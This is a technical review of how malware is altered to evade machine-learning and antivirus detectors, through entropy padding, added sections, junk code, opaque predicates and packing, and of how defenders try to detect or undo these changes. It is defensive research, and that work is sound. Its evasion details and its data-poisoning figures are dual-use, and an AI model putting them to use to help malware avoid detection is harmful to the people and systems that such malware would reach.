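Entropy measures how evenly a stretch of data uses the 256 possible byte values. If value *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the bytes, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

In a sequence of eight bytes with four zeros, two copies of the letter A, one B and one C, the shares are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, so the entropy is *H* = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75. Eight identical bytes have an entropy of 0. The maximum is 8, which requires all 256 byte values to be equally common. Encrypted and well-compressed data come close to this maximum.

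*Wavelet decomposition of software entropy reveals symptoms of malicious code* (Wojnowicz, Chisholm and colleagues, 2016) cites average entropies from an earlier collection: 4.34 for plain text, 5.09 for ordinary programs, 6.80 for packed programs and 7.17 for encrypted ones.

The effect on entropy depends on what the attacker adds. A program that uses 64 different byte values, including zero, equally often has an entropy of exactly 6 bits per byte.

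| Addition, relative to the original size | Entropy of the whole file |
|---|---|
| None | 6.00 |
| 10% random bytes | 6.47 |
| 50% random bytes | 7.21 |
| 50% zeros | 4.85 |
| 50% content with the same mix of bytes as the program | 6.00 |

Content from real software is closest to the last row, and a check on overall entropy will usually miss it. Zeros can also offset the high entropy of an encrypted part, so that the file's average is unremarkable. Wojnowicz and colleagues at the security company Cylance therefore cut each file into 256-byte blocks and measured how entropy changed from block to block. In their collection, entropy in malware tended to differ sharply between long stretches, while in legitimate software it varied more on a fine scale.

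The average entropy of a file's blocks can differ greatly from the entropy of the whole file. If the first half of a file is all zeros and the second half is all ones, the whole file has an entropy of 1, but almost every block has an entropy of 0. A threshold that suits one measure may therefore be badly wrong for the other.

### Sections, headers and filler

The section table provides several more signs of alteration. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (Abuadbba, Lamont and colleagues, 2025) collected about 4 million VirusTotal reports on Windows files. The average file had about five sections, and most had three. A file with 40 sections is therefore unusual, as is one whose section names look like random letters.

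Header values can also contradict each other or the rest of the file. For example, the creation time may be in the future, or the checksum may not match the contents. Both can occur in harmless files, because some build tools replace the creation time with a hash and many developers never set the checksum.

In *Against All Odds*, Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020) added three structural checks to a malware detector for a competition run by Microsoft. The checks flag files with nonzero bytes in slack space, an overlay that takes up too much of the file, or two identical sections that aren't empty. The detector classified a file as malicious if any of its components flagged it, and the rules allowed false alarms on at most 1% of benign files. The slack check therefore can't have flagged more than 1% of the organisers' benign files, which suggests that legitimate programs seldom keep data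 in slack space.

A limit on the overlay's share of a file lets an attacker append more bytes to a larger program. If the overlay may make up at most a share *t* of the finished file, an attacker can append up to *tn*/(1 − *t*) bytes to a program of *n* bytes that had no overlay. With a limit of 20%, that is 25,000 bytes for a program of 100,000 bytes and 250,000 bytes for a program of one million.

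### How much altered files grow

*A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues, 2023) used five automated methods to alter malware from a public repository. It measured how much the file size changed and, using 530 malicious programs, how often the altered versions evaded nine antivirus products on VirusTotal.

| Method | Mean change in bytes | Standard deviation | Mean evasion rate |
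|---|---|---|---|
| Changing DOS header bytes only | 0 | 0 | 1.21% |
| Changing the DOS header and stub | 0 | 0 | 1.27% |
| Appending benign content | +223,605 | 48,403 | 0.68% |
| Adding sections of benign content | +1,940,352 | 78,088,981 | 10.92% |
| A learned sequence of varied changes | −149,273 | 754,661 | 44.11% |

The mean for added sections is a poor guide to a typical file. The standard deviation is 40 times as large, so a few enormous files must account for much of the mean. The last method made files smaller on average, probably because its software library rebuilt them more compactly. It was also the most successful against the antivirus products, so a check only for unusually large files would have missed much of the problem. But the comparison doesn't show that shrinking a file helps it evade detection, because this method also differed from the others in its target classifier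 and in the changes it could make.

Newer data show the same wide differences. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, ran five generators in six set-ups on tens of thousands of malicious programs. On one of their two collections, the method that adds sections increased file size by more than 1,000% on average, while three other set-ups kept growth low. Small programs weigh heavily in this average, since adding a megabyte to a 20-kilobyte program increases its size by 5,000%. Košťál and Jureček also discarded oversized outputs from one generator, some of them over a gigabyte. They did not test whether the altered programs still worked, so some of the growth may come from files that an attacker could not use.

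A vendor usually can't measure how much a file has grown, because it has only the altered version. It has to judge whether the file's size is unusual for a program, which is much harder.

*FGAM* (Li, Zhang and Guo, 2023) used samples of 500 files to compare benign software with malicious programs injected with content equal to 10% or 50% of their original size. File size distributions did not differ noticeably at either level. Entropy still overlapped with that of benign files at 10%, but was clearly higher at 50%. The injected bytes started out random, which helps explain the rise. Content copied from benign programs might not have produced it.

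Injecting less content lowered the evasion rate only slightly. When Li and colleagues inserted the content before the first section, 90.6% of the altered files evaded their target classifier at the 10% level and all of them did at 50%. With the content at the end of the file, the figures were 93% and 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that too much injected content makes the deception fail, but their classifier labelled every file in the 50% group benign. Only a separate entropy check would have stopped those files, and an attacker who expected one could have used the smaller amount.

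### Ordinary files are varied too

Size is a weak sign of alteration because ordinary programs range from under a kilobyte to many megabytes. Making a program half as large again moves it only a short way along that range. *Bytes to Threats* compares 86,812 benign and 114,737 malicious Windows programs and finds that their sizes overlap heavily. Malware includes more very small files, but the two distributions soon converge as size increases.

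Entropy separates the two groups better. Benign programs in the same collection cluster around 5.8 to 6.3, while malware is more spread out, with spikes at high values that may come from particular packers. The published error rates for the test set imply that flagging every file with an entropy of 7 or more in the bytes given to the classifier would catch about 27% of the malware (about 4,700 of 17,211 files) and wrongly flag about 2.3% of the benign files (about 300 of 13,022). The classifier in *Bytes to Threats* seems to have learned a similar rule, since it wrongly flagged 14.24% of the benign files in this range but only 1.94% of benign files overall. These figures are for ordinary malware, and the share of altered files in this range could be higher or lower.

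Constant filler also occurs in real malware. Abuadbba and colleagues grouped files that import exactly the same functions and then looked for sections that recur within each group. One group contained 10,295 copies of a program that steals banking credentials. Each copy had between 10 and 50 sections, many with random names. Four of the ten most common sections had an entropy of 0, and one of those four appeared about 15 times per file.

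Abuadbba and colleagues think the malware developers added these sections to change the file's hash, and perhaps to make analysis harder. Nothing suggests that the developers were targeting a machine-learning classifier, and more than 20 antivirus products flagged the files anyway. The filler can help defenders, because repeated sections link files whose hashes differ. Abuadbba and colleagues linked up to 58% of the files in their data to others by matching sections, compared with about 20% using ordinary file hashes.

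A section can also have an entropy of 0 because it has no bytes on disk. Legitimate programs have such sections too, often to reserve memory for variables. This probably explains a section that Abuadbba and colleagues call "camouflage" in a large family of worms, since its shortened hash, d47e, matches the MD5 hash of empty input. A check for constant filler should therefore look at a section's length as well as its entropy.

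### One altered file in 10,000

Suppose a check flags 60% of altered files and 1% of benign ones. In a test with 5,000 of each, it flags 3,000 altered files and 50 benign ones, so 98% of the files it flags are altered.

Now suppose that a vendor uses it where only one file in 10,000 is altered and the rest are benign. For every 10,000 files, the check raises on average 0.6 correct alarms and 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones. The chance that a flagged file is altered is

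0.6 / (0.6 + 99.99) ≈ 0.6%.

Catching more altered files would hardly help. Even if the check caught all of them, only about 1% of its alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right at the original catch rate, the check could flag at most six in 100,000 benign files. Researchers can't establish a rate that low by testing a few hundred programs.

Whether 100 false alarms matter depends on what the vendor does with them. Blocking 100 of every 10,000 legitimate programs would be unacceptable. An analyst would need about 1,000 hours to examine the flagged files, at the ten hours per program that Raff and Nicholas report. But an emulator that needs eight seconds per file, as in OBELISK, could run all 100 in under 15 minutes, compared with 22 hours for the full 10,000.

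The vendor would have to run the check on files that the classifier labels benign, because those include the successful evasions. Checking only files with uncertain scores would miss every altered file that the classifier labeled benign with high confidence.

### One input to a score

A weak check can also contribute to a combined score. The check in the example flags 60% of altered files and 1% of benign ones, so an alarm multiplies by 60 the odds that a file is altered, raising them from 1:9,999 to about 1:167, which is still low. Suppose the file also comes from a download site that is 50 times as common among altered files as among benign ones. If the two signs are independent, the odds rise to about 3:10, a probability of 23%.

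Many structural signs aren't independent. Adding one large section changes the file size, the number of sections and possibly the entropy, so multiplying the ratios for all three would count the same change three times. A model trained on all the signs together can allow for this.

Wojnowicz and colleagues measured the value of such combinations for ordinary malware. On a set that was half malicious, a model that used only a file's mean entropy was right 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a score for the pattern of entropy along the file raised this to 73.3%. Neither model would be accurate enough to block files, but entropy also improved much stronger models. In a separate test on programs infected with hidden code, a model based on more than a million text strings detected 80.90% of them while wrongly flagging about a third of one percent of benign files. Adding the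 entropy patterns raised detection to 82.97% at a similar false alarm rate.

The EMBER2024 features follow the same approach. Besides the parser warnings mentioned earlier, they include details of the digital signature and the linker's record of build tools, so contradictions in a file can affect its score without deciding it. Košťál and Jureček found that generators had relatively little success against the EMBER2024 classifier. The classifier also detected 97.6% of the unaltered malware in one of their collections, compared with 42.1% for the older EMBER model. The structural features may have contributed to this, but Joyce and colleagues also trained their classifier on more recent files, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

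Quiring and colleagues' system gives some evidence about altered files. Five attackers tried to get 50 malicious programs past three detectors that gave yes-or-no answers, with a limit of 2 megabytes per file. Of the working samples that got past at least one detector, 23% evaded Quiring and colleagues' system, 58% evaded the runner-up and 94% evaded an EMBER-based baseline. No sample made by adding benign content to the overlay or to a new section evaded their system. Besides its structural checks, the system had four EMBER-based models without header features, a monotone model and hand-written signatures, and Quiring and colleagues did not report how much each part contributed. One team got all 50 programs past the system by hiding the malicious code in encoded form, which none of the three structural checks was designed to find.

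### Detectors trained on altered files

A defender can train a second model to distinguish altered files from unaltered ones instead of choosing signs by hand. Košťál and Jureček's two sets, with 44,347 and 33,596 altered programs, could supply the examples. It is hard to ensure that the model learns signs of evasion rather than quirks of the software that produced these files.

One generator made 47.5% of the programs in the larger set. The set-ups that needed benign content took it from a few portable applications and parts of the Chromium browser, so a model could do well by recognising content from those programs. It could also learn to recognise the library that rebuilt the files. Louthánová and colleagues note that the library behind one of their methods changes a file's structure significantly. Such a model would flag legitimate programs processed with the same library and might miss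 malware altered with a different one.

The sets also understate how much files grow when altered. When several generators succeeded on the same program, Košťál and Jureček preferred versions no more than 1.5 times the original size, and excluded anything above 25 megabytes. A fair test of a trained detector would use files altered with a generator and benign donor programs that were both absent from training. It would also include benign files rebuilt by the same library with nothing added.

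An attacker who knows about the second model has to satisfy both. If *f* is the malware classifier and *d* is the detector of alterations, the altered file *z′* needs

*f*(φ(*z′*)) = benign and *d*(φ(*z′*)) = unaltered.

To such an attacker, the two models are one stricter classifier. Suppose half of all altered versions evade *f* and a tenth of those also evade *d*, so 5% evade both. An attacker who submits one version of each program succeeds 5% of the time. But if the attacker can privately test 20 versions of each program, and each has an independent 5% chance, at least one will succeed for 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of programs. Versions of the same program probably tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but reporting only the 5% figure would still overstate the detector's security.

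An attacker who can't test privately has to query the real system, and those queries can reveal the attack. Quiring and colleagues' system stored each file it flagged and rejected later files whose byte statistics were too similar to those of a stored file, even if its classifiers classified them as benign. It did not store files it passed, because submitting a harmless program twice could then have caused a false alarm. This kind of defence works best against long series of small changes. The most successful team in the competition tested its files on its own models first and needed only 741 queries.

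An attacker may also be able to corrupt the training data. Košťál and Jureček trained malware classifiers on data that included altered malware labeled "benign". When these files made up 0.5% of the training data for one collection, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A detector of alterations could presumably be corrupted in the same way if its training data included altered files labeled as unaltered. A vendor that takes its labels from antivirus verdicts runs this risk, because the altered files that evade most products are the most likely to be mislabeled.

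## Whether dead code can be found and removed

An attacker can add instructions to a program instead of data. The added instructions can include API calls that a classifier associates with benign software, and the program's headers don't separate them from its original instructions. To remove them, a defender has to work out what the program does. This is fairly easy if nothing refers to the added code, but harder if the code runs without having any effect or sits behind a condition that is never true.

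### Reachability, liveness and conditions

This program contains a routine that it never uses:

```
main:
    print "hello"
    stop
greet:
    print "good morning"
```

Reachability analysis starts at the first instruction and follows each jump and call, marking every instruction that could run. It then deletes whatever is unmarked, which in this case is `greet`.

In the next program every line runs, but two of them make no difference:

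```
total = price + tax
spare = total * 7
spare = 0
print total
```

Liveness analysis works backwards from the end, tracking which values the program may still need. The last line uses `total`, so the line that calculates it stays. Nothing reads `spare`, so both lines that set it can be removed.

The condition in this program is an opaque predicate:

```
if n * (n + 1) is odd:
    print "never"
print "done"
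```

Reachability analysis keeps the second line because the program refers to it, and liveness analysis keeps it because printing has a visible effect. To delete the line, a tool has to prove that the condition is always false. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even and the condition can never be true. Once the tool has proved this, it can delete the branch and then the multiplication, whose result is no longer used.

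Deleting dead code doesn't always remove the features it added. If a tool deletes a dead call from a Windows program, the function's name stays in the import list, from which EMBER takes some of its features. To remove those features, the tool also has to delete imports that the remaining code doesn't use.

### A normalizer tested on antivirus scanners

Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues (2005), in *Malware normalization*, built a tool that removes junk instructions and puts shuffled code back in order before a scanner reads the program. (It also has an unpacking stage.) A shuffled program might look like this:

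```
    go to A
B:  print total
    go to C
A:  total = 2 + 3
    go to B
C:  stop
```

The program adds, prints and stops, but its lines are in a different order. If execution can reach an instruction only through unconditional jumps, one of those jumps is unnecessary, and the tool replaces it with the code it leads to. Repeating this step gives `total = 2 + 3`, `print total`, `stop`. An unreachable line just before A would prevent this, because execution would seem to run from that line into A and the tool would keep the jump. Removing unreachable code first therefore helps.

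The tool finds junk by checking whether each piece of code with one entry and one exit leaves all variables unchanged. Adding 1 to *x* and then subtracting 1 meets this test. Liveness analysis alone would keep both operations if the program uses *x* later.

*Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection*, a later paper by the same group, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, describes how the tool identifies junk code. The tool first compares a piece of code with a list of known junk. Next it runs the piece on random values, and if anything has changed at the end, the piece is not junk. A theorem prover then checks pieces without loops, and a model checker follows loops for a limited number of iterations. The tool keeps any piece it can't prove is junk, so it may miss complicated junk that contains loops.

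Pieces of junk can also overlap. Suppose a program adds 1 to *x*, subtracts 1, adds 2 and subtracts 1. Removing the first two steps leaves "add 2, subtract 1", and removing the last three leaves "add 1". Both are correct, but a scanner would be given different code to match. The tool always removes the largest piece it can, which gives "add 1" here. The result may still differ from the malware author's original code, so Christodorescu and colleagues advise vendors to take their signatures from normalized malware.

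For the 2005 test, Christodorescu and colleagues made 3,000 shuffled variants of the Beagle.Y virus and another set with junk code inserted. They scanned every variant with four commercial products before and after normalization. The table shows the share of variants that the two products affected by the changes detected before normalization.

| Share of the program altered | McAfee, shuffled | Sophos, shuffled | McAfee, junk | Sophos, junk |
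|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.83% | 33% | 65.5% | 35.0% |
| 50% | 50.75% | 5% | 44.0% | 27.0% |
| 90% | 49.69% | 0% | 17.1% | 4.4% |

After normalization, every figure in the table rose to 100%. Norton and ClamAV detected all the variants even without it, because their signatures for this virus matched its data, which neither alteration changes. The later paper repeated the test with ten viruses, using 712 shuffled variants and 570 variants with junk. The alterations also reduced detection by Norton and ClamAV in this test, to between 67% and 90%, and normalization again restored all four products to 100%.

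These results are weaker than they look. The researchers wrote both the software that inserted the junk and the software that removed it, although they modelled the insertion on tools that virus writers used. The scanners matched signatures, which cover only a small part of a program, so they could still recognise a virus if the tool left junk elsewhere. A classifier that reads the whole file might be affected by the remaining junk. The published tests measured only the detection of viruses, so they don't show how many false alarms normalization would cause among legitimate programs.

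The tool was also slow and not fully automatic. Putting code back in order took 10 to 15 seconds per program, and finding junk took much longer, apparently around three minutes. Someone had to help turn the cleaned code back into a working program, because the disassembler (the software that translates bytes into instructions) sometimes made mistakes. A classifier that takes its features directly from the cleaned instructions wouldn't need the program rebuilt, but MalConv and EMBER would, because they take files as input.

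### Borrowing from compilers

Compilers remove useless instructions to make programs smaller and faster. *Using Code Normalization for Fighting Self-Mutating Malware* (Bruschi, Martignoni and Monga, 2006) applies the same techniques to viruses that rewrite themselves with each infection. Its tool replaces variables with the values or expressions assigned to them, simplifies the arithmetic, deletes instructions whose results are never used, and removes branches whose conditions it can work out. Each step can expose more code for the others to simplify, so the tool repeats them until nothing improves.

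They tested normalization on 114 samples of a virus called MetaPHOR, using only the short routine that decrypts the rest of the virus. They compared each routine with the original by measuring the distance between seven counts, such as the number of conditional jumps. Before normalization, 29 samples were at a distance below 1, and afterwards 85 (75%) were. Because the counts are whole numbers, a distance below 1 means that all seven matched the original's exactly. The normalized routines had about 57% fewer instructions.

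Bruschi and colleagues also compared the original with 1,000 functions from ordinary system programs. None matched exactly, and four were at a distance between 1 and 2. A scanner that accepted any distance below 2 would recognise 104 of the 114 samples and wrongly match about 0.4% of ordinary functions, or about four in a program with a thousand functions.

The tool left some useless instructions in place because they wrote to memory. A program can calculate the same address in different ways, so the tool often couldn't determine whether a later instruction would read the value, and it kept the write in case one did. The tool could also be slow. The short routines took less than a second each, but functions in ordinary programs took between 0.2 and 8 seconds. At those rates, a program with 3,000 functions would take between ten minutes and nearly seven hours.

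### Why no tool can remove everything

No tool can decide for every program whether a given line can run. Let *P* be any program, and consider

```
run P
print "finished"
```

The second line runs only if *P* finishes. A tool that could always determine whether that line can run could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Bruschi and colleagues cite a related proof that perfect detection of self-mutating code is impossible.

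Turing's result rules out a tool that can always correctly tell whether code is dead, but it allows one that sometimes answers "don't know" and leaves the code alone. Such a tool may still remove most of the junk that attackers insert in practice, though it has to do so without using too much computation or deleting too much working code. Experiments are needed to measure how well it does this.

Bruschi and colleagues argue that defenders should be able to do well because a virus that rewrites itself has to analyse its own code at each step, so its changes must be easy to compute and to reverse. The argument is reasonable for such viruses, but it doesn't apply to someone who alters a file on their own computer and sends out only the result. The altered file need not contain anything that can undo the change. A change can also be easy to make and hard to reverse, as with multiplying two large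 prime numbers.

Some practical evidence suggests that general rules can clean up much of a disguised program. Saidi, Porras and Yegneswaran of the research institute SRI International wrote a set of rules for a popular disassembler and tried it on Conficker C and Hydraq, two heavily disguised pieces of malware from 2009. For both, they could translate all of the cleaned code back into a readable programming language. But they were helping analysts study two particular programs, which is easier than cleaning every file that reaches a scanner.

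Attackers also change the kind of junk code they use. The later paper by Christodorescu and colleagues noted that opaque predicates had yet to appear in real obfuscation tools, but by 2015, each sample of one piece of malware contained more than 10,000 of them. The theorem matters more over this longer period because it means there will always be some kind of dead code that a given tool can't recognise, whether or not attackers look for it.

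### Detecting opaque predicates

Pierazzi and colleagues used opaque predicates to protect the code their Android attack adds, since a tool that can't resolve the condition has to keep the branch. *Targeting Infeasibility Questions on Obfuscated Codes* (David, Bardin and Marion, 2016) presents a method that resolves many such conditions. It is a form of symbolic execution, which treats a program's values as unknowns in equations rather than particular numbers.

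The method starts at a condition and works backwards through at most *k* instructions, collecting the equations they impose. It then uses a solver, a program for solving logical constraints, to check whether any values could give the condition the opposite outcome. If none could, the branch for that outcome is dead. Looking back only *k* steps keeps the constraint problem small, and the method treats anything earlier as unknown.

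A small *k* misses some opaque predicates, and a large *k* causes more false alarms. Suppose a program sets *x* to 3 and tests forty instructions later whether *x* is greater than 5. With *k* = 16, the method doesn't reach the assignment, so it keeps the branch. With *k* = 50, it reaches the assignment and marks the branch as impossible. But the method follows only the routes to the test that it has observed, usually in a recorded run, so this is a false alarm if another route sets *x* to 9.

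David and colleagues tested the method on 100 ordinary utilities and 100 disguised versions of five small programs, which together contained 5,556 opaque predicates and 5,183 genuine conditions. With *k* = 16, the method found every opaque predicate but also flagged 372 genuine conditions (7%), and the solver took 0.018 seconds per condition on average. With *k* = 50, it missed 12 opaque predicates and flagged 725 genuine conditions.

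The 7% matters most for undisguised programs, where every flagged branch is a false alarm. A tool that deleted each flagged branch would remove working code from a large share of legitimate software. Even if the tool changed only a copy made for the classifier, the classifier would lose part of the evidence.

David and colleagues then tried the method on X-Tunnel, malware used by a hacking group that several of its targets' governments have linked to Russian intelligence. Two disguised samples contained about 30,000 and 35,000 conditions, and all their opaque predicates came from just two formulas. One of them states that

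7*y*² − 1 ≠ *x*²

for all whole numbers *x* and *y*. Dividing a square by 8 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4. The left side therefore leaves 7, 6 or 3, so the two sides can never be equal. This also holds for a computer's 32-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2³² − 1, because 2³² is a multiple of 8.

David and colleagues report that the method missed opaque predicates amounting to 3% of all conditions and wrongly flagged another 8.4% to 8.6%. This means it missed about 8% of the opaque predicates, and about a fifth of the conditions it flagged were not opaque predicates. Because there were only two formulas, the researchers could recognise many of these errors afterwards by comparing each condition with the formulas.

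Around a quarter of the instructions in the two samples were dead, and nearly another fifth only helped calculate the opaque predicates. Removing both groups reduced one sample from about 507,000 instructions to 279,000 and the other from about 437,000 to 241,000. An earlier, undisguised sample had 232,000, so the cleaned programs were close to the expected size. The analysis took more than an hour and a half for each sample, which is far too long for routine scanning but acceptable for a few suspicious files.

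These results are evidence against the assumption that an opaque predicate protects code from static cleaning. They don't show how well the method would work on Pierazzi and colleagues' apps, because David and colleagues tested programs for ordinary computers, most with a handful of known formulas. The outcome also depends on how many additions the attacker needs. If a tool misses 8% of opaque predicates and an evasion needs three separate blocks to survive, all three would survive about 0.05% of the time if the misses were independent. They wouldn't be if one formula protected all three blocks, or if the attacker had tried the same tool beforehand.

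Legitimate developers also use opaque predicates to hinder copying, so a defender who treats them as a sign of malice instead of removing them could flag harmless programs. David and colleagues ran a harmless Windows utility through 32 packers, some of them commercial, and found 420 opaque predicates in the results.

### Live code that looks dead on Android

On Android, callbacks and reflection cause a more basic problem for reachability analysis, as Scano and colleagues warned. For example, an app may start a background task by calling `execute()`. Android then runs the app's `doInBackground()`, although no line in the app calls it. A tool that doesn't account for this rule will wrongly classify the task's code as dead.

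Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) measured how often static analysis tools miss code that runs, in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*. They ran 1,000 recent apps for five minutes each with random taps and inputs, and recorded which methods (the functions that make up an app) ran. They checked whether 13 static analysis tools had included those methods in their call graphs, which are maps of what can call what. On average the tools missed 61% of the methods that had run, and the best tool still missed at least 40%. DroidRA, a tool built to handle reflection, did not do significantly better.

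A cleaner that deleted everything outside such a graph would therefore remove much working code, and sometimes the malicious code too. Samhi and colleagues tested the 13 tools on Scylla, real Android malware that uses the system's job scheduler to start its harmful code. Only 4 found a path to the start of that code. A cleaner relying on any of the other nine would have deleted the malicious part and passed the rest to the classifier.

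These tools were not built to clean apps, and a cleaning tool could do better by keeping every method that Android might call. Many of the methods they missed belonged to libraries, which a malware classifier may not need. But tools with more precise call graphs tended to miss more of the code that actually ran, so a cleaning tool that kept more methods to avoid this would probably also keep many of the attacker's additions.

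Opaque predicates may be the easier target on Android. A solver can often show that a condition is always false from the few instructions before it, without knowing what calls the method. The tool could then delete the branch that never runs and keep every method that merely lacks a visible caller. But if that branch was the only visible link to a large block of added code, the tool would still have to decide whether reflection or a callback could reach the block.

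### Language models as cleaners

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether large language models can simplify obfuscated code. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025) compares the task to translation between human languages. A language model can produce plausible code that behaves differently from the original, just as a translator can produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. The model also returns its new version without a justification for each deletion, which a rule or a solver could in principle provide.

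*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) presents a large benchmark built from 2,092 small programs and six kinds of obfuscation. One kind, bogus control flow, adds branches and loops that don't affect the result. The models receive pseudocode, an approximate reconstruction of the source code. Pseudocode can't be run, so the benchmark can't test whether a model's answer behaves like the original. Instead, it scores how similar the two are by combining a neural network's comparison of their text with a check that they share the same inputs, function calls and return values.

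Code obfuscated with bogus control flow has a similarity score of 71.04% before any language model processes it. Of the ten models, the best raised the score to 73.34%, and four lowered it. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, cut the estimated effort of reading the code by 63% but lowered the similarity score to 69.38%. When the code was instead obfuscated by replacing instructions with equivalent ones, eight of the ten models lowered the score.

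We can't turn these scores into the share of programs that keep their meaning. The disguised code scores 71% even though it does exactly what the original does. A model could score 73% with code that behaves correctly or with code that doesn't. The general-purpose models in the benchmark date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

*Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) found that models sometimes remove or edit a genuine branch and return readable code that behaves differently. The paper calls this "semantic hallucination", and it is the error that would matter most to a defender. Models removed false branches more reliably when the prompt included examples of common opaque predicates and explained why each condition always gives the same result.

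There seems to be no published test of whether a malware classifier does better on code that a language model has simplified. Such a test would also need benign programs, since the model might remove unusual but genuine code from them, or make malware look more ordinary by rewriting it in a conventional style. It might be safer for the model to flag conditions that look opaque and for a solver to check each one before anything is deleted. The model's mistakes would then waste time, and any wrong deletions would happen because the solver analyzes only part of the program.

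## Whether unpacking undoes the evasion

Packing compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it in memory and starts it. A tool that removes dead code cannot read the program's instructions until the file is unpacked. If a static classifier receives the packed file, its score depends more on the outer layer than on the program inside. Unpacking the file first lets the classifier examine that program, but it removes only some alterations and leaves others intact.

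### Two ways to unpack a program

A vendor that recognises the packer can use a dedicated unpacker, which reverses that packer's compression or encryption without running the program. This is quick, but somebody has to study the packer first, and malware authors often modify existing packers or write their own. TrickGate, a packing service for criminals, kept changing and evaded detection for over six years, according to *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2025).

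The alternative is to run the program, usually in an emulator, until it has restored its own code. The tool then has to recognise when that has happened. The 2005 normalizer by Christodorescu and colleagues records every address the program writes to, and stops when the program is about to execute something it has written. Suppose a program begins like this:

```
100:  write "print total" at 500
101:  go to 500
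500:  (compressed data)
```

The emulator records the write to address 500. When the program jumps there, the tool finds the address in its record and stops. It copies the recorded values into a new version of the file and makes 500 the starting point. Some programs are packed in several layers, so the tool repeats the process until a run ends without executing newly written code.

This test works without knowing the packer, but it assumes that the program generates the same code in every environment. Malware that detects the emulator may never unpack itself there. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) lists other assumptions that general-purpose unpackers make, such as that the whole program is in memory at some point. The most complex packers restore only a fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction, so the complete program is never in memory for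 a tool to copy.

Christodorescu and colleagues tested their tool on 90 variants of the Netsky and Beagle viruses, made with seven packers.

| Scanner | Detected while packed | Detected after unpacking |
|---|---|---|
| Norton | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| McAfee | 57.8% | 94.4% |
| Sophos | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| ClamAV | 28.9% | 82.2% |

Some viruses still went undetected because the unpacked file started at a different address from the one in the scanner's signature. ClamAV also lacked signatures for some of the unpacked viruses. These scanners matched signatures, so the test doesn't show how much unpacking would help a trained classifier.

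A classifier could do worse on the unpacked files than the scanners did. The tool doesn't recover the list of imported functions, which an EMBER model uses but the scanners didn't need. The classifier's training data also matters. When Aghakhani and colleagues replaced all the unpacked benign files in a training set with packed ones, the classifier's false alarm rate on unpacked benign files rose from 3.18% to 16.24%. A vendor that starts unpacking files should therefore retrain its classifier on the unpacker's output.

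### Alterations outside and inside the packed program

Let *K* be a packer and *U* a perfect unpacker, so that *U*(*K*(*z*)) = *z* for any program *z*. An attacker can apply an alteration *T* after packing or before it:

*U*(*T*(*K*(*z*))) = *z*, but *U*(*K*(*T*(*z*))) = *T*(*z*).

If the attacker appends benign text to the packed file, the unpacker recovers the original malware and discards the text. If the attacker instead adds dead code to the malware before packing it, unpacking also restores the dead code, and the defender still has to find and remove it.

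Unpacking could even help the second attacker. The classifier might flag *K*(*T*(*z*)) because it looks packed, but label *T*(*z*) benign because the attacker designed the alteration to evade the classifier. A defender should therefore keep the verdict on the packed file as well as the one on its contents.

Real unpackers may not discard everything in the outer file. Christodorescu and colleagues' tool starts with a copy of the packed file and fills in the code it found in memory. Text appended to the packed file would probably remain in that copy, so the defender would also have to remove this overlay. Unpacking also does nothing to malware that the attacker never packed.

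When unpacking fails, the classifier may receive the packed file with its outer alterations intact. The 2005 tool returns a file unchanged if it detects no newly written code being executed. This happens with both ordinary programs and packed ones that stop before unpacking themselves, so a vendor can't tell the two apart from the output.

### What classifiers learn from packed files

Aghakhani and colleagues examined how static classifiers treat packed programs. They collected 50,724 Windows programs from 2017, of which 33,681 were packed malware, 12,647 were packed benign software and 4,396 were unpacked benign software. To control which packer each file used, they repacked these programs with nine common packers. They trained classifiers on static features without unpacking the files, and reported results for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Other classifiers, including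 MalConv, gave similar results.

| Training files | Test files | False alarms on packed benign files | Missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed malware and unpacked benign software | Collected files | 23.40% | 3.82% |
| One packer | Same packer | 3.54% to 9.93% | 2.70% to 8.85% |
| Eight packers | The ninth packer | 5.16% to 83.06% | 2.02% to 4.53% |
| All nine packers | Packed files as collected | 7.27% | 41.84% |

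The classifier in the first row was trained without any packed benign files. It wrongly flagged almost a quarter of packed benign files, but only 2.64% of unpacked ones. In another test, all the benign training files were packed with one group of packers and all the malware with another. When Aghakhani and colleagues swapped the groups for testing, accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, because the classifier had learned to recognise the packers.

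The second row shows that packed files can sometimes still be classified. Most packers leave some of the original file readable. UPX, for example, keeps one imported function from each library the program uses, and many packers preserve the linker's record of build tools. For files packed with Themida, a commercial packer, that record alone allowed 89% accuracy. Such remnants may separate malicious from benign programs in one collection without showing what a program does. For instance, headers of compressed archives in the files' resources occurred in 6,717 benign programs but 1,269 malicious ones.

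These remnants were much less useful with unfamiliar packers. The classifier trained on all nine packers missed 41.84% of the packed malware collected from real sources, where custom packers are common. Aghakhani and colleagues also wrote a packer that encrypted the whole program. The classifier still reached 72.67% accuracy, mainly because the benign programs in the collection were larger, which affected the size and entropy of the packed files. When those two features were removed and the others were selected again from a balanced set, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

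In another test, Aghakhani and colleagues added byte sequences and text common in benign files to 2,494 packed malware programs that a more carefully trained classifier had detected. Of these, 2,483 then evaded the classifier. The additions were in the outer file, so an unpacker that recovered only the original program would discard them.

### Why another study found little effect

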